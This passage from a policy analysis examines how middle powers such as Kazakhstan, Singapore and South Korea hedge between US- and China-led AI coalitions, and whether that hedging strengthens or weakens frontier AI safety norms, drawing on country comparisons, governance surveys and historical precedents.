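Washington does not seem to have treated signing the declaration as a betrayal. Japan and the United Kingdom signed in Paris despite the State Department's October warning about competing visions, and six days later both joined the inner group in San Francisco. The warning may have been aimed only at Chinese initiatives, or the declaration may be too weak to provoke objections. Signing has done the two countries little harm so far, so it is poor evidence of how far they would go against American wishes.

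### Influence over developers based elsewhere

The signatories' main weakness is that Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all American. The United States showed its control over a developer in June, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The companies would have to follow a US government order even if it conflicted with the Paris Declaration.

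The signatories' strongest tool is law. Finland, France and the Netherlands belong to the European Union, whose AI Office can inspect and fine a foreign developer that sells there, whether or not the company or the Commission signed anything in Paris. Losing the European market would hurt an American company much more than losing Norway's or Bahrain's. Britain may have some leverage over Google because Google DeepMind is based in London, but it has no power to make the company submit a model for testing.

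Expertise gives them some influence without legislation. American developers let the British institute test their models partly because its staff can find problems the companies have missed. If the nine governments published test results in a standard format, customers could compare the models, and Google and Meta might find it awkward to be missing from the repository. An institute could also test any of their products it can buy or download, without waiting for a signature. But it could do so only after release, and would see much less than a tester with the developer's help.

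A more ambitious plan is for middle powers to build their own advanced models. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted a proposal by Bengio and research institutes in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden for states to pool computing, data and talent. A joint laboratory would give its members a supplier that the United States could not cut off with an export rule, and they could set its safety practices themselves. The laboratory would probably still need American chips, and it would add a competitor to a race that many of its sponsors already consider too fast.

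## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the ten middle powers in the earlier sections signed the 2026 Paris Declaration, but none is known to have refused it. This is typical of these countries, which join some initiatives, leave their position on the rest open and rarely say no in public.

The table applies the two-part test to each country. It gives the country's position on four initiatives and the most demanding step it has taken to reduce severe harm from frontier AI. The supply column summarizes where the country gets its chips, models and investment, and whether it could switch suppliers.

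| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | Supply overall | Testing network | Call for Control | Costliest safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Joined | Joined | Hedges | Open | Joined | Signature |
| Singapore | Joined | Open | Leans American | Joined | Joined | Funded institute |
| India | Joined | Open | Leans American | Open | Open | Funded institute, small |
| Brazil | Open | Joined | Leans Chinese | Open | Open | Signature |
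| Indonesia | Open | Joined | Hedges | Open | Open | Signature |
| Malaysia | Open | Joined | Hedges | Open | Open | Signature |
| South Korea | Joined | Open | Aligned with the US | Joined | Open | Binding law |
| UAE | Joined | Open | Leans American | Open | Joined | Signature |
| Qatar | Joined | Open | Leans American | Open | Open | None found |
| Saudi Arabia | Open | Open | Unclear | Open | Open | Signature |

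Judged by membership alone, nine of the ten could be hedging, because each has joined one power's body and has either joined the other's or left that option open. The tenth, Saudi Arabia, has joined neither. This test is too loose, since it puts South Korea in the same group as Kazakhstan. Under it, silence counts as leaving the option open, and a country counts as aligned only if it has refused the other power's offer, which none of these governments has clearly done.

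### Disputable entries

India's position on WAICO is the hardest to classify. Officials decided in 2025 to stay out, but no minister has said so publicly. If its absence counted as a refusal, India would be the only country in the table classified as aligned under the test itself.

Kazakhstan has a binding AI law, and Brazil has binding rules on AI in its courts and elections. Both count only as signatories here because there is no evidence that these rules require developers to test frontier models. South Korea keeps the top grade despite its small fines and grace period because its duties on the largest models are already law. Malaysia has the weakest case for being a signatory. It signed none of the four summit declarations, and its grade depends on its membership in the voluntary group around the Hiroshima AI Process.

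A country may also be outside Pax Silica because Washington did not want it. Bean notes criticism that the coalition leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico, so the open positions of Brazil, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia may not be their own choice. Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), a data graphic, also shows Saudi Arabia in neither body, but this is weak support because it puts Vietnam on the sidelines almost four weeks after Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement.

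### Four possible explanations

A security tie to the United States best explains which countries joined Pax Silica. South Korea, the UAE, Qatar and Singapore all have close defence ties with Washington and joined. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia rely less on American forces and stayed out. Kazakhstan is an exception because it joined without an American defence guarantee, as is Saudi Arabia, which relies on American protection but has not joined. India has no alliance with the United States, but its border dispute with China gives it a similar motive.

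Chatham House argues that alignment can be the most rational choice for a state with an acute security threat, limited technical capacity or strong existing ties to a superpower. South Korea has the threat and the ties, while Kazakhstan has limited capacity but did not align. Chatham House also warns that aligned states may have to accept their patron's regulations, which has not happened to South Korea so far. Security ties do not predict safety commitments in these cases. South Korea has the strongest record in the table and Qatar the weakest, though both depend on American protection.

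**Dependence on American chips** varies too little to explain much of the difference in the countries' positions. All ten want these chips, and the licence rule of November 2026 covers Singapore as well as Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. Malaysia is the clearest counterexample, since its data centres need American processors, yet it joined only the Chinese-led body. Dependence may explain why none of the ten has openly rejected Pax Silica.

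**Trade with China** does not explain the differences any better. It fits Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which trade heavily with China and helped to found WAICO. But South Korea also trades heavily with China and is in the inner American group, while the three Gulf states sell China oil or gas and have not signed. A fair test would compare each country's trade with China as a share of its economy, but the exceptions are large enough that better figures would probably not change the conclusion.

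**Domestic capacity to test models** matches the safety column most closely. Singapore and South Korea are the only two of these countries in the testing network, and they have two of the three strongest commitments. But the argument is partly circular, because a funded institute is one of the grades of commitment, so countries with institutes are bound to score well. General technical skill is a better measure, but the UAE then doesn't fit the explanation. It has companies that build large models but no known public body that tests them.

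A comparison of ten countries cannot establish what causes these patterns. The countries were chosen because they had joined different bodies, so the table does not show how common each pattern is elsewhere. They are also not independent of one another, since three are neighbours in the Gulf and three are members of ASEAN. Recoding one or two countries would make some of these explanations look much better or worse.

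### The twenty-jurisdiction study

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on the safety column. It examines 19 countries and territories and the European Union, including five of the ten countries in the table: Brazil, India, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statutes, regulators' guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI, a wider class than frontier AI, or responded to a risk specific to it. They then looked for provisions in four areas:

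- assessment of systemic risk
- evaluation and verification
- prohibitions, with monitoring for breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

For each provision, the coding covers who had to act, how firmly the text was worded and whether it was legally binding. It also includes an entry for absence whenever a completed search found nothing, which most surveys of AI policy do not do. An AI model proposed many of the codes, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

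Schwab and colleagues found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions, and recorded 205 absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are binding, and more than half of these are from the EU (26) and Brazil (18). The researchers count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision but name only nine in their lists. The tenth is presumably the UAE, whose only binding rules apply inside a financial free zone in Dubai.

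| Country | Provisions | Binding | Source of the binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | AI Basic Act and its decree |
| Singapore | 27 | Fewer than 8 | Two sector laws and one on AI generally |
| India | 20 | 1 | Rules for online platforms |
| UAE | 32 | 2 | Data protection rules in the Dubai free zone |
| Brazil | Not given | 18 | Criminal, judicial and electoral rules |

South Korea has the fewest provisions of the four countries with a known total, but half of them are binding. It is also the only jurisdiction outside the EU that has placed binding duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether those duties include evaluating a model. In their abstract, they say only the EU has such a duty, but in their detailed findings they also cite Article 30 of the Korean Act. This contradiction does not affect South Korea's grade in the first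 table, because its law separately requires operators to assess and reduce risks.

At least one Gulf government, the UAE's, addresses severe risk. Its documents contain nearly three quarters of the sample's prohibitions on loss of control, including a principle that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. But these documents are guidance, and no Emirati rule requires anyone to report a serious incident.

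In the wider sample, too, a government's choice of partners predicts little about its laws. Japan and South Korea are both treaty allies of the United States and members of Pax Silica, but Japan, unlike South Korea, has no binding provisions. Brazil and Kenya both helped to found WAICO, but Brazil has 18 binding provisions and Kenya has none. The Kenyan parliament is considering a bill that would place mandatory duties on developers.

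Testing capacity has not led to law either. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification are in binding law. The most demanding bills outside the EU come from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, while countries with stronger AI industries mostly prefer voluntary measures. Schwab and colleagues ask whether regulatory ambition falls as the local industry grows, but leave the question open. None of the four bills has passed, and a strict bill has few consequences for a government until it becomes law.

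The study has limits. The researchers chose the sample for variety, not at random, and 16 of the 20 jurisdictions belong to the Hiroshima group, so governments already interested in AI rules are probably overrepresented. A rule's legal form also doesn't reliably show how it works in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", while South Korea has a binding law that officials barely enforce. The sample still supports the main pattern in the first table, that governments write about the risks of advanced models far more often than they place duties on the companies that build them.

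### Whether the room to hedge is shrinking

The Associated Press report *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (ABC News, 2026) cites experts who think countries' opportunity to choose freely between the two powers may be shrinking. Korolev's account offers a way to judge this. It holds that hedging becomes harder as rivals balance against each other more openly, and that hedgers then need some form of protection.

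American policy has become more explicit since August. In the middle of that month, Diarra (2026) reported in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* on a State Department letter that had not yet been sent. The department issued a public warning in October, and the San Francisco Declaration followed in November. Governments now know much better what Washington wants, but they still don't know what it would do to a country that ignored the warning.

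So far only one side is applying pressure. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain, but does not call on any of them to leave Pax Silica. If Beijing did ask them to leave, staying in both bodies would become much harder.

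In Korolev's terms, uncertainty has fallen somewhat, but the countries can still avoid the choice. They differ more in their protection, as South Korea's memory chips give it a much stronger position than Kazakhstan's uranium does.

The draft letter could also affect countries that have no interest in joining WAICO, the Chinese organisation. Brookings points out that the text never names China, so the "duplicative" initiatives it rules out could include a group of middle powers building their own models or cloud services. If Washington read it that way, governments would lose both the option of joining WAICO and the fallback that makes hedging possible.

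### What would close or widen that room

The technology may matter as much as the diplomacy. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), builds four scenarios from two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems are ahead of open-source models and other cheap substitutes.

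In the Carnegie scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few American companies have models that nobody else can copy, and Washington has both the means and the incentive to restrict them. The scenarios for the other combinations of speed and gap size are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

For a hedging state, the size of the gap between American and Chinese models probably matters more than the speed. If the gap is small, a government that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one, so an American threat to cut off access gives less leverage. If the gap is large, the government has no adequate second supplier, whatever organisations it has joined. Brookings describes today's Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain, which suggests that hedging states still have some room to switch.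 But a small gap would not help a country that could not get the chips to run those models.

The June cut-off of Anthropic's models was a brief example of Chokepoint World. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, but their favoured status did not protect them from the cut-off. The US government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, then lifted both restrictions.

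Winter-Levy recommends that countries find a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off, because this helps in almost every scenario and helps most in the dangerous ones. The advice suits South Korea far better than Qatar or Kazakhstan. Winter-Levy also advises governments to keep their options open and gather information when the right choice is unclear, but warns that if they wait for complete clarity, it may be too late. This warning applies to states that hedge mainly by not answering invitations.

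Brookings proposes a more ambitious plan for preserving choice, which it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would share what is too expensive to build alone, such as large training runs, computing and testing, and each would decide for itself how to use the results. They would work inside Pax Silica where their interests matched Washington's and outside it where they needed their own capacity. Brookings would start with AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the technology than about its price.

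Public purchasing would provide much of the demand. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, while the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion of public money for AI "gigafactories". If governments committed part of their normal spending to one another's suppliers, they could create a market for them without new taxes.

The plan would need several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings admits that the likeliest sources could provide only tens of billions. It would also not end dependence on American chips, because Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings wants to build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Washington could respond with conditions on chip licences, stricter cloud contracts or pressure through its security relationships. The plan is designed around Europe, Japan and South Korea, with India as a possible later member.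 Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Malaysia, which hedge most clearly in the table, have no obvious place in it.

RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is more pessimistic. It argues that rapid progress in AI will frustrate middle powers' hopes of autonomy and may widen the gap between them and the great powers. But it also predicts that the leading powers will still depend on resources and partners abroad. If both predictions are right, states that supply something scarce will keep some bargaining power, and the rest will find hedging harder.

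All of this concerns supply. There is little sign yet that middle powers are losing room to hedge on safety rules. Singapore and the UAE signed the Call for Control, with its request for mandatory testing, in September, and Washington still included both in the San Francisco group two months later. But a signature is easy for Washington to tolerate. A harder case could come if South Korea's ministry has to decide whether to enforce the AI Basic Act against an American developer after the grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest.

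## Whether hedging strengthens or fragments safety norms

A government can still sign a call for mandatory testing and keep its place in an American coalition. This freedom could strengthen safety norms, because the same expectations would gain supporters on both sides of the rivalry. It could also weaken them, if governments use it to collect memberships that require nothing. A norm is a shared expectation about how states or developers ought to behave, and three measures help to show whether it is getting stronger:

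- Overlap of membership: how many governments belong to both rival bodies or support the same safety text.
- Agreement between texts: whether documents from different forums ask the same people to do the same things.
- Changed behaviour: whether a state or developer takes a costly step against severe risk that it would not otherwise have taken.

The number of countries that endorse a safety norm can be a poor guide to how much it changes conduct. A declaration may win many signatures from both camps without changing anyone's conduct, while a law in a single country may change how companies work everywhere.

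### How norms spread, and how rivals contest them

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt a new standard, though many norms never get past this stage. Once enough governments have adopted it, others follow quickly in a "norm cascade" because they want to look legitimate or to belong. Finally, the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it. Women's suffrage took about 80 years to reach 20 countries, and then 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years.

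A norm cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also needs some critical states, meaning those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. By May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on landmines, and by December 124 had joined the treaty. The ban spread even though the United States stayed out. A frontier AI safety norm would be harder to spread without the United States or China, because their companies build nearly all of the models.

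Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish a norm's existence from compliance with it. One sign that a norm exists is that governments feel obliged to explain why they break it, as the United States did over its landmines in South Korea. By this standard, the norm that developers should test their models is more established than the summit declarations suggest. Even the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, asks developers for voluntary tests before release. The main disagreement is over who may require these tests.

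Governments may also change a norm as they adopt it. Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* argues that they seldom accept or reject a foreign norm whole. Local officials and thinkers usually rework it to fit their existing beliefs and practices, a process Acharya calls localisation. ASEAN's voluntary guides and South Korea's emphasis on labels and rights may be examples.

When governments reword a safety commitment, it can be difficult to tell whether they are adapting it to local conditions or weakening it. One check is whether the new text still imposes any duties. South Korea's law still requires operators of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks, while the New Delhi Declaration imposes no duties on anyone.

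*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) examines how dissatisfied governments use one international institution against another. They may move an issue to an existing forum that suits them better (regime shifting) or create a rival institution. Either way, an established institution must already have rules that the challenger's rules conflict with or significantly change.

AI safety barely meets the first condition. Before Pax Silica and WAICO, no intergovernmental body had binding rules for frontier models that covered both camps, and neither of these two is known to have written any. They compete over suppliers and influence, but so far there have been few common safety rules for them to fragment.

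The clearest disagreement over rules is between two texts from 2026, both of which Kazakhstan signed. In June, 35 countries signed the American statement on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In September, the leaders behind the Call for Control asked for mandatory testing before release.

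### The overlap sum

A simple way to measure overlap is to divide the number of countries in both bodies by the number in at least one of them. ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration in August, and WAICO began with 29 founders. The Times of Central Asia knew of only one country in both, Kazakhstan. Adding 25 and 29 counts Kazakhstan twice, so one has to come off the total:

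1 ÷ (25 + 29 − 1) = 1 ÷ 53, or about 1.9%

On the latest lists, Pax Silica has 26 countries, not counting the European Union, and the WAICO agreement has 37 known signatories. Only one of the 62 countries across the two groups is known to have joined both, an overlap of about 1.6%. That share has fallen because both groups have grown without adding another known shared member.

If the two bodies had drawn their members at random from the UN's 193 states, they would share about five countries (26 × 37 ÷ 193). They share only one, so governments seem to be dividing into two groups. This division is better evidence about supply and diplomacy than about safety.

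By contrast, 90 countries, including both superpowers, support the New Delhi Declaration. The table compares it with the other main texts and bodies by the number of countries listed by name.

| Text or body | Countries | Share of UN members | Names severe risks from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 | 47% | No |
| 2025 Paris statement | 58 | 30% | No |
| WAICO agreement | 37 | 19% | Not in the official summaries |
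| Bletchley Declaration (original signatories) | 28 | 15% | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 27 | 14% | Yes |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 26 | 13% | No |
| Call for Control | 20 | 10% | Yes |
| 2026 Paris Declaration | 9 | 5% | Yes |

Only the New Delhi Declaration has the support of more than a third of UN members, and it contains no norm on severe risk for other countries to adopt. The table understates support for Bletchley because the EU signed but only six of its members were listed separately. Counting all 27 brings the original total to 49 countries, or 25% of UN members, still less than a third.

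Agreements with many signatories often impose weak duties because they can include only what the least willing signatory will accept. Suppose that, of 90 governments, 20 would accept compulsory testing, another 30 would accept nothing stricter than a duty to report incidents, and the other 40 would accept no duty at all. A host who wants 20 signatures can require testing, one who wants 50 can require only incident reports, and one who wants all 90 can require neither. The list of 90 signatories would not show that 20 of them would have accepted compulsory testing.

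At least eight of the first 20 countries to back the Call for Control belong to Pax Silica, and at least two, Kazakhstan and Kenya, have signed the WAICO agreement. This overlap between the camps is small, but it means more because the governments asked for a specific measure, mandatory testing.

### Brokers between the powers

Tran argues that middle powers can help rival systems of rules converge. The argument starts from the problem that nobody can fully trace how a large model reaches an answer, and methods that explain answers afterwards can mislead. In one experiment, a model labelled huskies as wolves because there was snow in the background. Tran expects this opacity to last because developers gain more from improving performance than from making models interpretable, and governments increasingly treat technical details as secrets.

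Tran argues that trust has to rest on audits and certificates like Singapore's. The United States and China cannot reliably check each other's systems, which creates an opening for a third country that both find credible. Tran uses the term "technological swing states" for countries with the technical ability and political flexibility to play this role.

Tran draws an analogy to drug regulators, who approve medicines whose workings they do not fully understand, relying on clinical trials and then watching for harm after release. The analogy also shows the argument's main weakness. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market, but however carefully Singapore's institute tests a model, no developer has to act on the result, and neither superpower has agreed to accept another country's certificate.

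The best evidence of bargaining power in Tran's case studies concerns chip supply. After the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep using American equipment in their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. South Korea had gained from being hard to replace, but this did not change any safety rules. Tran acknowledges that the study covers only three countries and does not offer a full causal theory.

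In Tran's defence, the United States and China have not yet needed a broker. Trump and Xi have agreed that "joint guardrails" are needed but have not published any. If they ever set limits on models, each would want proof that the other was complying, and neither would welcome the other's inspectors. The testing methods that Singapore and its partners have compared could then become very useful. This is a good reason to continue the work, but it is a prediction about future influence.

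Tran's argument is strongest as an explanation of agreement between texts, since brokers can carry wording and methods from one forum to another. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) provides some evidence of such agreement. It analysed 327 documents from 2015 to 2024, drawn from ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC, a Pacific trade forum that includes both the United States and China. A language model did the initial coding, and the researchers checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand.

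All four forums prioritized the same ten themes. They also pursued similar goals by different means, which Turobov and colleagues call functional equivalence. For example, to reduce bias in algorithms, APEC uses regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, while the African Union wants data sets that properly represent Africans. The researchers conclude that countries can work together without adopting identical laws.

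This conclusion is less encouraging for frontier safety because the ten themes include education, gender equality and climate policy, but not severe risk or model testing. Two governments could agree completely about skills training and still have no common view of when a model is too dangerous to release. The documents also predate both Pax Silica and WAICO. They record what governments planned, so they cannot show that different methods worked equally well.

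### Shopping among forums

The opposing view is that hedgers weaken norms by forum shopping. A government that wants good relations with everyone signs commitments that require little of it, and hosts who want many signatories write undemanding texts to win over such governments. More demanding texts then attract few signatures and look like failures.

Kazakhstan fits this description well. Between June and September 2026, it endorsed American, Chinese and Nordic-led texts, none of which required it to change how anyone tests a model.

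This argument best explains overlapping memberships, because it shows why governments can add them with so little effect. It also predicts that the weaker texts will have long lists of endorsers. It is less convincing as a complaint about hedgers in particular, because American allies such as Britain and Japan also endorsed the New Delhi text, and any pressure to soften it probably came from the United States.

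Choosing a side would not have made the hedgers' commitments stronger. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, its relations with China would suffer, but its duties on frontier safety would stay the same. The choice would matter for safety norms only if one of the two organisations had safety rules that the other lacked.

Critics could answer that hedging governments do harm by what they leave undone. Among the ten countries compared earlier, the three that hedge most clearly on supply, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Malaysia, have made no safety commitment stronger than a signature. The three with a funded institute or a binding law, Singapore, India and South Korea, all lean toward the United States or are aligned with it.

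But Qatar also leans toward the United States and has no recorded safety commitment. A shortage of money and specialists may explain the hedgers' weak record as well as their diplomacy does. Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations, so the claim that hedging causes inaction is plausible but unproven.

### Leicht's case for working at home

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that middle powers' declarations and laws can do much about frontier models. The essay argues that AI safety advocates should stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers through middle powers, and should instead help these countries cope with the models that reach them.

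Leicht's main example is the European Union. Its AI Act ought to influence American companies because they want European customers, and he accepts that the code of practice for general-purpose models implements the safety rules well. But he doubts that the EU would enforce a rule that became truly burdensome, because a developer could ask the US government for help. He also suspects that the European rules add little transparency beyond SB-53, a California law on frontier developers.

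Part of the argument is that rules that reach foreign companies through a large market work best while politicians pay little attention, because officials can settle the details and companies can build the rules into their routines. AI is now too prominent for that. Leicht thinks that open attempts to constrain American developers from abroad have even backfired, since opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as European imports. Middle powers that make such attempts also use scarce influence on benefits that go to the whole world.

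He thinks advocates should work on three problems instead. Criminals and terrorists may use AI against rich countries whose governments are poorly prepared. AI may move income from local workers to American companies that the local government cannot tax. Uneven access to powerful systems may start or worsen wars. Misuse looks like the most practical of the three to work on, because many governments are already rebuilding their armed forces and could include defensive technology in their plans.

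This advice is sensible, but it separates development from deployment too sharply. A government cannot easily protect its banks and power grids from a model that finds software flaws unless it knows what the model can do. To find out, it needs skilled testers and, ideally, access before release. A testing institute is therefore useful at home even if it never influences a developer, and middle powers could use Leicht's own reasoning to justify funding one.

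Some middle powers control things AI companies cannot easily replace, which challenges Leicht more directly. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) points to ASML's lithography machines and reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of China's silicon. Liu proposes that countries with complementary strengths form small coalitions, which would make it harder for a superpower to coerce any one of them.

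Leicht concedes that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal". A supplier that carries out a threat to restrict exports may also be unable to make that threat again. In one of Liu's own examples, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea built up its own producers. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) is also pessimistic, and describes smaller nations as already "dangerously dependent".

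Leicht's argument best explains the changes in behaviour, and especially why there have been so few. No developer is known to have withheld a model because of a declaration that middle powers signed. The argument is weaker at explaining exceptions such as the British institute's access to American models and the duties South Korean law places on foreign developers.

### How two earlier disputes ended

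Intellectual property is a useful test of whether overlapping institutions converge. In the late 1970s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection in developing countries. They turned to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in which each member has one vote. Developing countries wanted lower standards for themselves, and the two sides could not agree.

The United States and other rich countries then moved the issue into the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Developing countries expected to discuss mainly counterfeit goods, but the United States pushed for much more, partly by threatening trade sanctions. The TRIPS agreement of 1994 set minimum standards for all WTO members, which they could enforce against one another through the WTO's dispute procedure. Developing countries had to accept it or lose the tariff cuts in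 the wider deal.

The two institutions did converge. In 1994 and 1995, as Morse and Keohane recount, WIPO's assembly passed resolutions to help countries meet their TRIPS obligations. Governments had argued inside WIPO for years, so shared membership had not been enough to produce agreement. They agreed when the trade negotiators could withhold something that nearly every government wanted, and largely on the richer countries' terms.

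A second case shows that smaller states can sometimes have a similar effect through law. After the September 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council greatly expanded a list of terrorism suspects whose assets every state had to freeze. The people on it had no proper way to appeal. In 2002, Sweden tried to get three of its citizens removed from the list, and the Council at first refused. When Denmark proposed an ombudsperson in 2005, few people at the UN expected the Council to agree.

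In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied UN Security Council sanctions to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national. The Security Council created an ombudsperson's office the next year and strengthened it in 2011. By 2013, 26 people had been removed from the sanctions list this way, and the Council had rejected only three requests. Overlapping membership did not prevent the dispute, since France and Britain belonged to both the Council and the EU. The Council gave way once European courts could stop the sanctions from working in 27 countries.

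This history counts against Leicht's broader claim that middle powers cannot constrain a policy that great powers want. The court succeeded because it ruled on what European governments could do in Europe, and the Council needed their cooperation. American developers similarly need European customers, although the US government may defend its AI companies more strongly than it defended a list of suspects.

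Neither case matches AI exactly, because patents and asset freezes already had detailed rules, while most AI safety texts contain only aims. But in both cases, institutions converged when one could withhold something the other needed. The United States can withhold chips, and if it made access to them conditional on the June statement's approach to regulation, many hedging states would probably adopt lighter rules quickly. Their texts would become more alike, but safety would get worse. The EU can fine developers, and South Korea's ministry can order a company to suspend its service. If either used its power against a developer that had ignored a serious risk, other governments would have a working rule to copy.
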